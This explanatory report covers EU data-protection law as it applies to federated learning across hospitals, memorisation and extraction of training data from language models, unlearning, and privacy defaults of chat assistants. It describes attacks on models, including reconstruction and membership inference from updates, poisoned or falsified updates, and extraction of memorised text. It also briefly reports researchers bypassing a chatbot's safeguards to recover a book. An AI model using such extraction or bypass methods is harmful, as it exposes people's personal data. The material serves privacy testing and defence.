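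Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a finished model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant.

This test can apply to updates too. Anyone who has the shared parameters can add hospital C's update to them to get the model that hospital C trained. If that model is not anonymous, the update is very unlikely to be anonymous either.

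For the three hospitals, the answer may differ between the things they exchange:

- **A single, unmasked update** is the riskiest. Unless a test shows that it reveals nothing about individuals, the hospitals should treat it as health data.
- **A masked message** looks random to the company. Under *EDPS v SRB* it may not be personal data for the company, provided the company has no realistic way to obtain the secret numbers.
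- **The total** needs its own test, because masking does not change it. A low ε would be strong evidence that it is anonymous. The EDPB's "No Inference" test also asks what depends on one person's data, although the GDPR does not set a maximum ε.

If an update is personal data, hospitals that send it to the company are disclosing patients' data, and their legal ground and health-data exception must cover that disclosure too. If the update leaks, the hospitals may have to report a data breach. The rules on transfers outside the EU also apply. *AI and federated learning*, a page by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists lower exposure to the transfer rules as an advantage of federated learning, since only aggregated updates cross borders. That advantage is certain only if the aggregate is anonymous, and the firm says that locally trained models may still contain residual personal data.

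In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's supervisory authority, IMY, reviewed the project and concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct. The project ended without an extension. Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to the technique, provided that organisations assess its specific risks.

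The Swedish project used tables, like the triage project, so the reassuring results with images would not have been enough to show that its updates were safe. The tester the three hospitals plan to hire should attempt both membership inference and reconstruction, and should attack both single updates and their total, from the position of the company and from that of a participating hospital. The partners could start with secure aggregation, which does not reduce accuracy, and add noise if the total still reveals information about patients.

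| Threat | Main measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider intercepts an update | Encrypted connection | The server can still read it |
| The server studies one hospital's update | Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or trusted hardware | The total, and flaws in the chosen technology |
| The server sends out altered parameters | Checks by each hospital before training | Changes that the checks miss |
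| Participants subtract their own updates or compare rounds | More sites, and the same sites in every round | Participants who cooperate with each other |
| A participant reconstructs data from the average | Differential privacy | Lower accuracy, and some risk if ε is high |
| A user of the finished model finds out who was in the training data | Differential privacy during training | The same |
| An intruder enters a hospital's own server | Access controls and encrypted storage | The original records, which none of the other measures protects |

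## Checking data quality and bias when the data cannot be pooled

When records stay in the hospitals and secure aggregation masks the updates, the software company can see neither patients' details nor any mistakes in them. Recital 69 leaves the AI Act's data governance rules in force, so the company, as the provider, must still show that records it has never seen were good enough to train on.

### What Article 10 requires

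For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act covers training data, validation data (used to choose settings such as the number of rounds) and test data (used to measure the finished model). The current text requires all three to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors (the European Commission's *Article 10*). They must also suit the people and the setting for which the provider intends the system. The preamble extends these standards to the labels, which are the answers a model learns from (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*). In the triage project, the labels are the urgency levels that staff assigned.

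The provider also needs suitable practices for managing the data. These cover where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, which biases could harm people, and what data are missing.

Datasets may meet the quality criteria in combination, so Hospital C's 1,000 records do not have to represent every kind of emergency patient, as long as the 10,000 records together do. The company still has to know what the datasets contain as a whole. Article 74 of the AI Act also entitles supervisory bodies to access the datasets, so the contract with the hospitals should allow on-site inspections.

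### Where privacy and data quality conflict

Developers who pool data can compare the sources with each other. According to *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a 2025 paper by the AEPD (Spain's supervisory authority) and the EDPS, developers using federated learning cannot do this and may struggle to judge how credible each source is. Suppose the project uses level 5 for the most urgent patients, but hospital C's software uses level 1 for them. Every level from C is a valid number, but the model learns from C's records that the hospital's sickest patients can wait. Anyone who saw the three hospitals' tables side by side would probably notice the mismatch.

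Some groups are too small to measure at a single site. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, trained models to predict deaths in American hospitals. They included only the 49 of 207 hospitals that had at least 100 deaths, so that each would have about 25 in its test data. Splitting 25 deaths by age or ethnicity would leave very few in each group.

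Secure aggregation can also hide a bad update. In data poisoning, someone adds false records to the training data to bias the model or make it less accurate. A participant can also falsify the update itself, and a broken device can do similar damage by accident. The usual defence is to look for updates that differ from the rest, but with secure aggregation the server receives only their sum. In the earlier example, the hospitals' updates of 5, 7 and 9 added up to 21. If hospital C sent 12 instead of 9, the server would receive 24 and could not detect the error.

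Data minimisation also conflicts with checking for bias. If ethnicity does not help the model judge urgency, the hospitals should leave it out of training. But without it, nobody can check whether the model misses more emergencies in one ethnic group than in another. Leaving it out does not prevent such bias, because other fields, such as known illnesses, can be linked to ethnicity.

### Using sensitive data to detect and correct bias

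Ethnicity is a special category of personal data under the GDPR, so using it requires an exception. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act offered one to providers of high-risk systems. It treated correcting bias as a matter of substantial public interest, which is a ground for an exception under the GDPR (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 70*).

Article 4a, its replacement under the AI Omnibus, also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, or from tools outside the high-risk category. It also says that providers should be able to use the exception to prepare before the high-risk duties start.

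EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended allowing such processing only where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious. The final text allows it for the newly covered organisations only where the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but sets no separate threshold for seriousness.

The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

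| Condition in Article 4a | How a check for ethnic bias in the triage model could meet it |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The hospitals try such data first and record the result |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | The testing program can read the ethnicity field, but the training program cannot |
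| Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | Two named analysts at each hospital have access, and the system logs each use |
| No transmission to other parties and no access by them | The ethnicity field stays in the hospital |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends, whichever comes first | The hospital deletes the test extract but keeps its medical files |
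| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The hospital adds them to its GDPR records of processing |

Tests on synthetic patients are weak evidence of whether a model is biased, because the generator may reproduce small groups badly. Anonymised totals can show the result of a check, but somebody first has to match each patient's ethnicity with the model's errors for that patient. The hospitals would therefore have a good argument for using real data, provided they had tried the alternatives.

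A check that runs inside each hospital is compatible with the ban on transmission, but it is less clear who may run it during training. Article 4a authorises the company as provider, whereas the hospitals hold the data and become deployers only when they use the system. They should settle this with their supervisory authority or find another exception in the GDPR.

The deletion rule is also awkward, because developers have to keep checking for bias as the model and the patients change, and each new check will need its own justification. Even with access to sensitive data, developers may not always be able to build a non-discriminatory system, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out.

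### Checks that work without pooling

The partners can start by agreeing on a definition of every field, including its units, its codes, what a blank means and when staff record it. Timing matters because a model may be tested with information that would not be available when it makes its prediction. Tertulino and colleagues tested a model on one hospital's data and added the number of diagnosis and procedure codes, which staff assign only at discharge, and the AUC rose from 0.888 to 0.925. An ordinary accuracy test cannot reveal such a fault, because the fault improves the score.

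Labels need a definition too. Staff at all three hospitals could rate the same 20 invented patients, which would reveal a reversed scale or different rating habits without using anyone's data.

Each hospital would then run the same program on its own records and produce a quality report. The report could list the number of patients by age group, the share of blanks, impossible values and the average pulse at each urgency level. At hospital C, the average pulse would probably be highest at the supposedly least urgent level. For patients who appear at more than one hospital, the AEPD paper mentions private set intersection, a method for finding entries common to several datasets without exchanging the datasets.

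After training, each hospital tests the shared model on patients whose records it kept out of training, and the server adds up the results. The partners can calculate error rates for all hospitals together from each site's counts. But Tertulino and colleagues note that the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare outcomes, cannot be calculated from each site's summary. The sites would have to combine the model's individual scores, or histograms of them, through secure aggregation.

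These checks require engineers and lawyers to agree on what "complete" or "representative" means for each field. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 180 people who work with data in the EU, found important gaps between current practice and legal expectations, and a need for better cooperation between technical and legal staff.

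### A good average and a bad result at one hospital

Suppose the three hospitals want to know how often the model misses emergencies among patients aged 75 and over. A missed emergency is a patient whom staff placed in one of the two most urgent levels and the model placed lower. The partners have agreed that the rate must not exceed 10%. Each hospital tests the model on a fifth of its records:

| Patients aged 75 and over | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
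|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies according to staff | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Emergencies the model missed | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Missed-emergency rate | 5% | 5% | 25% | 7% |

If the hospitals send their counts through secure aggregation, the company sees only the total, which is 14 missed emergencies out of 200. This 7% rate is within the limit, but the total does not show that the model missed one in four emergencies at hospital C.

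A sample of 20 is small, so five missed emergencies give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. Even so, if C's true rate were 5%, a result this bad would occur only about once in 400 tests. C can repeat the test with different patients set aside each time until it has used all 1,000 records. If it then finds 25 missed emergencies out of 100, the interval narrows to between 17% and 35%, clearly above the limit. C should not rely on the model for this age group until the partners have found the cause.

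Hospital C most needs a separate result, but its small counts are the most likely to reveal something about a patient. The partners could agree that no hospital shares counts for groups of fewer than ten emergencies. For those smaller groups, the hospital would check the rate itself and report only whether it is above the limit.

The partners also need to compare groups across all the hospitals. *FedFACT* (2025) distinguishes global fairness, which concerns differences between groups in the combined data, from local fairness, which concerns differences between groups within one site's data. A model can be locally fair at every site but globally unfair. For example, two hospitals might each have 500 emergencies. The first has 400 younger and 100 older patients, and the model misses 5% of both groups. The second has 100 younger and 400 older patients, and the model misses 20% of both. Overall,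 the model misses 40 of 500 younger patients (8%) and 85 of 500 older ones (17%).

Differences of this kind appear in real records. In the 49 American hospitals, the best model of Tertulino and colleagues was worse at ranking older patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.839 for patients under 65 and 0.788 for older ones. Across individual hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.772 to 0.871. The results for men and women were similar. The researchers note that lower scores for older patients are common when age is a strong predictor, so the gap does not prove that the training was at fault.

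How the updates are weighted can also leave a hospital worse off. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this with heart disease records from four hospitals. Weighting the hospitals by number of records instead of equally raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3%, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%.

### Filtering out faulty updates

Malkani mainly studied rules that protect a shared model from faulty or malicious updates. One simple rule uses the median (the middle value) of the updates instead of the average, so a single extreme update has little effect. Researchers usually test such rules with dozens of equally large participants, but Malkani tested them in groups of four to six real hospitals or regions, in over 54,000 training runs.

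Some rules cannot work in such small groups. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to withstand a single faulty one, so the three hospitals could not use it.

Weighting by size can also make a filter ineffective. In a collection of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data, so the weighted median equalled that centre's update. The same would happen with Hospital A in the triage project because it holds 60% of the records. With the parameter values from the earlier example, 0.50 at A, 0.80 at B and 1.10 at C, the weighted median is A's 0.50, while the unweighted median is 0.80.

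Filters may also penalise an honest hospital for having unusual patients. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital had 30 training records and sent the most unusual updates. The unweighted median gave it about half its normal influence, and the weighted median gave it none. A subtle attack was harder to filter out because its false values stayed within the normal differences between hospitals. The attack hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but reduced it by 9.5 points under the unweighted median.

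Malkani therefore advises monitoring the results at each hospital. This is also more practical for the triage project, since ordinary filters require access to the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. After each round, every hospital could test the new shared model on its own patients, and the partners could return to the previous version if the results worsened anywhere. Finding the source of the problem would be harder. Repeating the round without hospital C and comparing the totals could identify C as the cause, but it would also expose C's update.

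### What nobody can prove without seeing the records

Cryptography can replace some of the missing trust. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) describes a system in which each site attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its update. The proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a hospital could prove that its local model's error on a registered set of records is below an agreed limit.

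George and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that those records are genuine or representative. If hospital C registered records with a reversed urgency scale, its local model could still fit them well and pass.

The same problem affects fairness statistics. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which sites encrypt their counts for each group and proofs reject impossible values. The proofs would stop Hospital C from reporting 30 missed emergencies out of 20, but not from reporting one instead of five. The choice of measure also matters. Ali and colleagues report a large improvement in demographic parity, which requires the model to give a positive result equally often in each group. This would be a poor goal for triage, because older patients may need urgent care more often.

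Even when hospitals report their counts honestly, the counts depend on how accurate the labels are. If staff at hospital C regularly underestimate how ill older patients are, a model that copies their judgments will seem to miss few emergencies. The hospital could compare the urgency levels staff assigned with what happened later, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. This comparison would still leave out people who never reached the hospital.

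Someone therefore has to look at some of the records. Under federated learning, an independent clinician with a legal ground for access can still visit each hospital and compare a random sample of records with the original files. If the clinician checks 100 records and finds no wrong labels, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The company can include that result in its documentation without receiving any records.

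## Testing whether a trained model still holds personal data

The finished triage model has perhaps 50 parameters, too few to contain 10,000 patient records. But like an update, it may still reveal a patient with a rare illness.

Language models have far more capacity to store training data. Suppose the hospitals also fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 discharge letters, one per patient, so that it can draft new ones. The model might also reproduce parts of the original letters word for word. The hospitals need to test for this before staff use the model, and certainly before anyone outside receives it.

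### What makes a model memorise text

Early research showed that the problem was real. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, confirmed 604 passages of training data in the output of OpenAI's GPT-2. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. Later studies identified several causes:

- **Repetition.** Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.
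- **Model size.** Within the same family, larger models memorise more of the same data.
- **Rare strings.** A model can predict "take one tablet daily" from general patterns, but it can predict a particular patient's phone number only if its parameters retain that number.

The length of the prompt also affects how much a tester finds. In a 2022 study, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the tested passages word for word when given a 50-token prompt, and 65% when given a 450-token prompt.

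Models memorise some texts much more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, that probability exceeded one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

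Commercial chatbots have filters and refusal training, but these do not reliably prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovered 95.8% of a Harry Potter book almost word for word, but they recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1.

At the other extreme, Google's researchers detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, the model they trained with differential privacy.

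A patient's letter, like an obscure novel, is less likely to be memorised than Harry Potter, unless the hospital's software saved it several times. But books are an imperfect guide to personal data. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work for Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), observe in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026) that many studies measure memorisation in general rather than memorisation of personal data.

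### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model's parameters contain personal data, storing or sharing the model is processing under the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is free of personal data only if the likelihood of extracting such data from the parameters, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. This applies to each person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough.

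The assessment covers all means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including unintended ones such as a leak of the model. An authority may expect tougher tests for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can access. Some models are designed to hold personal data. For example, a voice generator fine-tuned to imitate one person necessarily contains information about that person.

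The EDPB lists evidence that authorities may consider, none of it conclusive:

- how the developer selected, reduced and filtered the training data, and which training methods it used to limit memorisation
- audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned
- the ratio of training data to parameters
- who tested the model, when, how, against which attacks and with what results
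- the impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice and what the developer told deployers about remaining risks

If the documents do not show that the measures to anonymise the model worked, the authority can find a breach of the accountability duty. A developer therefore cannot avoid the GDPR just by declaring its model anonymous.

The answer also determines what happens if the developer trained the model unlawfully:

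| The finished model | Who uses it | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Retains personal data | The developer | An order to delete data also prevents their later use, and the violation counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interests |
| Retains personal data | Another controller | That controller must have checked the model's origin, and the violation can weaken its own legal ground |
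| Is demonstrably anonymous | Anyone | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself, only to new personal data that users enter |

An authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed data. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The developer may be able to avoid deletion by retraining the model. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that prohibits the use of data processed in violation of data protection rules.

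### Hamburg's opposite view

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. It gave two main reasons.

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens. The fictional name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters only reflect how such fragments tend to follow one another. According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), neither the fragments nor these relationships refer to a person the way an IP address or a vehicle number does. The model generates each answer anew and does not retrieve it from storage.

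The second reason is the effort an attack takes. Under the case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or requires disproportionate time, cost and labour. The HmbBfDI thought both grounds might rule out extraction attacks. In 2023 researchers extracted over 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees, but the HmbBfDI said this sum left out their expertise and time, and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

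On this view, a hospital can store any language model on its server without processing personal data, and the developer's unlawful training does not affect the hospital's use. Patients have rights over the training data and the system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model's parameters.

### Comparing both views with the measurements

The fact that models split text into tokens is a weak argument that they hold no personal data. A patient file could also be split into single letters, none of which reveals anything about a patient. The test is whether the correct order can be recovered. When a model continues a passage with exactly the right 50 tokens more than half the time, its parameters contain that order in some form. The EDPB makes the same point in legal terms, stating that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

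The HmbBfDI also noted that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from a model, but the model could still hold some personal data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate also applies to a model with 70 billion parameters, which is far larger than any they trained, the model could hold about 31 gigabytes. That is only around 0.05% of 15 trillion tokens of training text, but it is enough to store 100 bytes about each of 300 million people.

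The argument about effort is better, because most private individuals appear rarely in web text and a stranger who receives a plausible address from a chatbot cannot tell whether it is real. But a neighbour who already knows half the facts may recognise the rest without the training data. The developer has the training data and can check any output against them.

The measurements also contradict the claim that every language model contains personal data, since memorisation ranges from undetectable to almost a whole book. The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits this evidence better than either general rule. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took the middle position that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they occurred often, and that the prompt gives access to them. This describes most cases well, though Carlini and colleagues also recovered some text that appeared in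 only one document.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, seems to have changed its mind. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), it told users that training data become "irrevocably incorporated" into models, without mentioning its earlier paper. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch reports from two independent sources that the authority expressly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's training.

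Other authorities were divided. Denmark's had taken a similar view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated data, as the HmbBfDI noted in its 2024 paper. Baden-Württemberg's authority stated in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from numerically coded data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. When the BfDI consulted the public in 2025, two thirds of the responses favoured a risk-based assessment, one sixth considered language models always anonymous, and one sixth considered them never anonymous. Only 30 responses were evaluated, more than half from business, so these shares describe the debate but do not establish whether models hold personal data.

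Courts have considered memorisation in copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics because simple prompts could recover them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of its training pictures because it did not store them. Neither judgment applied the GDPR, but both relied on facts about the specific model.

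Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines follow the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB*. Whether a model contains personal data could therefore also depend on who holds it. The answer may differ between a developer with the training data and the parameters and a clinic that can only use a narrow transcription function. The clinic would still need evidence about what it could realistically obtain.

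### A test procedure

The hospitals can test their letter-writing model in six steps:

1. **Choose the threats.** A nurse can type prompts, while a company that receives the parameters can run millions of prompts and remove every filter. The EDPB names membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction as attacks to consider.
2. **Prepare test data before training.** The hospitals plant invented letters in the training data and randomly set aside real letters that the model will never see. If the excluded letters were all newer, a test might detect their dates instead of their absence from training.
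3. **Set a threshold.** The law gives no number. The hospitals could decide that one confirmed leak of an identifiable patient's health data is enough to stop the release.
4. **Measure recovery against a baseline.** A correct answer counts as evidence of memorisation only if the model gives it more often for training letters than for excluded ones. Testers should attack the model with its output filters on and off.
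5. **Document everything**, including failed attacks and the number of attempts.
6. **Test again** after every fine-tuning, every compression of the model and every important new attack.

The last step matters even if the new training data concern other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar et al., 2025) found that adding personal data could increase memorisation of other personal data by up to about 7.5 times.

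An invented letter might give the fictional patient Torvald Quist the random file number 482913. A model that never saw the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Testers can also detect partial memorisation by having the model rank all *N* possible numbers by probability. A measure called exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the true number's rank with *N*:

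exposure = log<sub>2</sub> *N* − log<sub>2</sub> rank

With a million possible numbers, exposure is about 20 if the model ranks the true number first and about 10 if it ranks it 1,000th. Without memorisation, exposure would usually be close to 1. An exposure of 10 is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, even if the model never prints the number.

### A worked example

Suppose the testers enter the first half of each letter and count how often the model reproduces the next 30 words exactly. All figures are invented:

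| Letters | Recovered from training data | Recovered from excluded letters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, planted once | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Invented, planted ten times | 41 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Real | 46 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |

The 12 excluded letters contained standard sentences that the model could produce without having been trained on those letters. Subtracting that baseline leaves 34 recoveries per 1,000, or about 680 among all 20,000 letters (95% confidence interval roughly 390 to 970), so the model fails the test.

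The results for the planted letters suggest that repetition is a cause, and the hospitals discover that their software saved many letters several times. They delete the duplicates and fine-tune the original model again, with fewer passes over the letters. This time they count only passages with details specific to a patient. None of the excluded letters produced such passages in the first test.

If a tester tries 100 real letters and recovers nothing, almost 600 patients could still be exposed. If 600 of the 20,000 letters (3%) were recoverable, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, about 5%. Finding nothing in 3,000 letters would lower that limit to about 18 patients. Since the EDPB's standard applies to every individual, and a program can enter the prompts, the hospitals should test all 20,000 letters.

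One attempt per letter is also too few. If the model produces a patient's diagnosis in 1% of its answers, a single attempt misses it 99% of the time, while 500 attempts have an over 99% chance of finding it at least once. Bortnikov and Gosten list estimating the chance of extraction over repeated attempts, called probabilistic discoverable extraction, among the practical methods that respondents suggested.

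Even a perfect test result covers only the attacks the testers tried. Of the consultation's responses on such tests, 33% described the remaining risk as extremely low, while 28% said the tests provide little evidence about anonymity. The BfDI's own guide for public bodies recommends regular simulated attacks and, where possible, smaller models to reduce memorisation, according to the law firm Loschelder (2026).

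### When someone asks for erasure

If Anna Berg asks a hospital to delete her letter, an employee can find and remove its row in an ordinary database, but nobody can find such a row among a trained model's 8 billion parameters. The hospital therefore needs to plan for her request before training.

Objections are easiest to act on before training starts. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and using them, and letting people opt out without giving reasons. It treats both as extra safeguards where they go beyond what the law requires. After training, objections have less effect. The HmbBfDI told Meta's users that an objection would stop future training but would not undo training already done.

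A controller then has three main options.

**Suppressing outputs** means using a filter to block Anna's details before a user sees them, or training the model further to make it less likely to produce them. This works quickly, but the information may remain in the parameters. A filter for her name may also block answers about other people called Anna Berg and miss a description that omits the name. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer at certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Earlier ChatGPT answers had falsely stated that he had been sentenced to prison. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run the model without such a filter.

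Retraining the model without the letter reliably removes its influence, provided no copy remains in the data. Doing this after every request would be extremely expensive for a large general-purpose model, but it may be quite cheap for the hospitals, because they only fine-tuned an existing model. If they used low-rank adaptation, they can discard the small set of added weights and train new ones on the other 19,999 letters. They could collect requests and retrain every month, and use a filter to protect Anna in the meantime. A developer who says erasure is impossible should therefore specify which stage of training they mean.

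**Machine unlearning** changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Pesch disputes developers' claim that this is impossible, arguing that it is usually possible but costly. She warns, however, that removing one person's data can make other people's data easier to extract, so a filter may sometimes be better. Borkar and colleagues also found that removing personal data could cause a model to memorise other personal data.

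In the BfDI's consultation, 76% of the responses on people's rights favoured measures applied to inputs and outputs, and only 4% considered unlearning usable. These responses show what organisations find practical, but they don't establish what the GDPR accepts as erasure. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) lists incomplete erasure and the disclosure of training data as separate risks, and an input or output filter mainly addresses disclosure. The DSK, the conference of German data protection authorities, has named the operation of models with memorised data as a possible subject for legislation.

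### How well unlearning works

Unlearning often appears successful under one test but fails under another. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined methods designed to remove information while keeping the model useful. The treated models retained on average 21% of the information they should have lost. When the researchers stored each parameter in only four bits, a common way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed many parameters so slightly that rounding reversed the change.

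Asking the same question repeatedly can also recover information that a model seems to have lost. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that information missing from models' single most likely answers reappeared when researchers sampled several answers.

The hospitals should therefore run the same tests after unlearning as after training, on the compressed version that staff will use. The best comparison is a model retrained without Anna's letter. If testers can recover her diagnosis more often from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, the unlearned model still holds her data. The hospitals should also retest other patients' letters. Because this model takes little compute to fine-tune, they might as well use the retrained model instead of the unlearned one.

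### When protective design gets in the way of people's rights

In *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018), Veale, Binns and Ausloos argued that measures which make people harder to identify can also prevent them from exercising their rights. A skilled attacker may still be able to identify someone in the data, even when the controller says it cannot find that person's data to provide a copy or delete it.

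Apple's voice assistant Siri, for example, stored recordings under a random identifier instead of the customer's account. Transport for London tracked phones through Wi-Fi in Underground stations and replaced device addresses with codes. Both designs reduced some risks, but people could not access data about themselves.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not keep identifying information solely to comply with the regulation. Keeping every key that links data to people, in case somebody asks, would give thieves a new target and conflict with data minimisation. But if people provide additional information that identifies them, their rights apply again.

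That reply is convincing where identification would require collecting more data. It is weaker where a controller could have let people keep their own identifier, or chose a design to avoid requests. Veale and colleagues wanted controllers to treat the loss of rights as a drawback of the design and justify it openly in the impact assessment.

The hospitals face this conflict when they delete their training extracts. Early deletion protects patients from a break-in, but afterwards nobody can test whether the model memorised Anna's letter, or retrain the model without it. Since the hospitals must keep the medical files anyway, each could store a protected list of the file numbers and versions it used for training. The hospital could then find Anna's letter, test the model for it and exclude it from the next training run, without keeping a second copy of all 20,000 letters.

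## Setting the defaults of an AI product

Suppose the software company turns its waiting-room chatbot into a phone app for home use. Anna Berg, the fictional patient with porphyria, asks it whether she can take a new painkiller. She will probably never open the settings, so the company's defaults determine what happens to her question.

For an assistant, the four limits in Article 25(2) of the GDPR support the following defaults:

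| Setting | Limit concerned | Default the article supports | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Extent | Off, unless training has its own legal ground and needs these conversations | Whether an opt-out is enough |
| Storage of conversations | Storage period | Automatic deletion once the purpose ends | Whether a chat history may last until the user deletes it |
| Memory across conversations | Amount and extent | Off, or limited to facts the user asks it to keep | Whether memory is part of the service |
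| Shared conversations | Accessibility | Visible only to people the user chooses | What counts as the user's decision to publish |
| Files, accounts and tools | Amount and accessibility | No access until a task needs it | How narrow the access can be |

### Whether an opt-out from training is enough

With an opt-out, the company trains on a user's conversations until the user turns training off, whereas an opt-in requires the user to turn it on first.

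One argument for making training opt-in is that Anna uses the app to get an answer, and the company can give her one without training on her question.

The argument for an opt-out relies on the words "each specific purpose" in Article 25(2). Training is a separate purpose, so if a company has a legal ground for it, the article only forbids using more data than the training needs. The usual ground is legitimate interests, which lets people object but does not require their agreement first. If training always had to be off by default, companies could in practice use only the data of people who had agreed.

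The opt-out argument fits the wording better, but the company still has to prove that it needs the conversations of everyone who does not object. Suppose 10 million people use the app and 5% would opt in. If training on those 500,000 volunteers' conversations improves the model just as much, the other 9.5 million people's conversations are unnecessary and the opt-out default fails the necessity test. But volunteers may differ from other users, so training on their conversations alone might improve the model less. A company that has never compared the two has a weak case for necessity.

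Supervisory authorities have accepted opt-outs in some cases. In a statement of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training and did not call for an opt-in.

Belgium's authority, the APD, announced a decision about an app for creating personalised chatbots on 17 November 2026 in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. It accepted legitimate interests as the ground for training on ordinary conversations because users could reasonably expect this, the company needed it to make answers more coherent, and several safeguards were in place. But the company needed explicit consent to train on sensitive data, such as information about health, sexual orientation or religion, and did not have it.

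The APD reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply. After that, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two failings. The parties had 30 days to appeal. The announcement does not mention Article 25, so the decision supports the opt-out argument only indirectly.

The distinction is hard to apply in a general chatbot, because Anna's question about a painkiller is also health data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping allow some leeway for sensitive data that slip through filters, but a scraper has no contact with the people concerned, while an app company can ask every user for consent. The company cannot obtain explicit consent with a switch that is already on, given the Court of Justice's ruling on pre-ticked boxes in *Planet49*.

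Training on ordinary conversations by default, with an opt-out, can be defensible if the company has tested whether it needs them and can reliably exclude sensitive ones. For an app about symptoms, training should be off by default.

### What the main assistants did in autumn 2025

The table gives the defaults for adults' personal accounts in autumn 2025, as the companies described them in their help pages and announcements. Companies change these settings often, so a buyer should check the current ones and save a dated copy.

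| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | On, with an opt-out | On in the choice screen, with an opt-out | On, with an opt-out |
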